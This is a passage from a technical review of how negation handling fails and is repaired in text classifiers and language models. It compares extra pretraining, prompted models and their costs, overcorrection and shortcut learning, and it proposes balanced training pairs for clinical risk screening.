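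With extra pretraining, the larger RoBERTa's accuracy rose from 64.9% to 68.0%. The original CondaQA study measured 54.1% for the same model without extra pretraining, so the details of fine-tuning can affect accuracy more than the extra pretraining does.

Accuracy on ordinary inference mostly held, but one version of the training sharply reduced factual recall. Rezaei and Blanco trained the larger RoBERTa both on this exercise and on predicting whether the next sentence would contain a negation. Its error rate on one set of negated facts fell from 14.3% to 0.8%, but its accuracy on the affirmative versions also fell, from 15.5% to 3.7%. The lower error rate can result from this lost recall, since a model that no longer produces the correct place for something won't wrongly repeat it when the sentence contains "not". Rezaei and Blanco warn that random answers are enough to do well on negated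 facts.

### Prompting a language model instead

Weng and colleagues also prompted the three language models to detect negation directly, using ten worked examples. The F1 scores were 0.974 for GPT-5.3 Chat, 0.957 for Gemma 4 and 0.950 for Qwen3.6-Plus, all slightly below the best small detector's 0.985. GPT-5.3 Chat matched that detector on symbols such as "(–)", but Gemma 4 detected only 82% of them. Stronger models have been released since, so prompting can probably do better now.

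The models differ far more in cost than in accuracy. On the 1,200 test reports, GPT-5.3 Chat took 35 minutes and cost $21.80, while ALBERT took about a minute on a rented computer and cost one cent. Processing 10,000 reports would cost about $180 with GPT-5.3 Chat and eight cents with ALBERT. Both amounts are small compared with the cost of having staff review hundreds of false alarms.

The choice of model matters more in the studies of negated hate, where small open models did much worse than o3. Replacing a fine-tuned classifier with a small prompted model could therefore leave much of the problem unsolved. None of these studies compared a language model's risk ratings of whole reports with a fine-tuned classifier's.

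### When every "no" counts as safe

A repair can overcorrect by teaching the model to treat any negation as a sign of safety. Suppose a developer adds 500 pairs such as "reports suicidal thoughts" and "denies suicidal thoughts" to the training data. The denial is always low-risk, so the model can fit every pair by giving "denies" a strongly negative weight without connecting it to "suicidal". It may then rate "denies taking her insulin" as reassuring, although the patient has missed her medication.

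Luz de Araujo and Roth observed a similar error in their 2023 study. "Is Natalie dating Sophia?" means the same as "Is Sophia dating Natalie?", but the two questions differ if "dating" becomes "lying to". Models trained on only one of these patterns tended to give the other the same label, and did worse on it than models trained on neither. In a more extreme case, they trained a sentiment model further on tests that only compared its predictions before and after an edit. A model can pass many such tests by always giving the same answer, and this one then labelled 95% of ordinary film reviews negative, although fewer than half were.

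Few of the trials included texts that would expose overcorrection.

| Repair | Ordinary text | Cues absent from training | Double negation | Negation that raises risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negation detectors | 96% to nearly 100% of real findings kept | No separate result | Some cases, no separate result | Not tested |
| Perspective wrapper | Not in the main test | Only "not" tested | Not tested | Not tested |
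| Edited film reviews | Slightly better | No separate result | No separate result | Not tested |
| Training on HateCheck | Worse | No separate result | Not tested | In the training data |
| Pretraining on negation | Mostly unchanged | Probably better | No separate result | Not tested |
| Prompted GPT-5.3 Chat | Close to the best detector | No separate result | Too few cases | Not tested |

Better training pairs would make the shortcut useless. For each cue, the developer can write equal numbers of four kinds of text: an affirmed harm, a negated harm, an affirmed safeguard and a negated safeguard. "Did not harm herself" is low-risk and "did not take her insulin" is high-risk, so the cue alone does not predict risk. No sum of separate word weights can fit all four kinds, as with the reviews "good", "bad", "not good" and "not bad". Adding texts in which the cue negates something irrelevant,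 as in "has suicidal thoughts and does not smoke", also encourages the model to learn scope.

The developer should mix these texts with ordinary reports and hold some constructions out of training, such as "free of suicidal thoughts" and "cannot rule out suicidal intent". If the repaired classifier scores the held-out constructions correctly and still catches reports such as "does not feel safe at home", it has learned more than to weight the word "no" differently.
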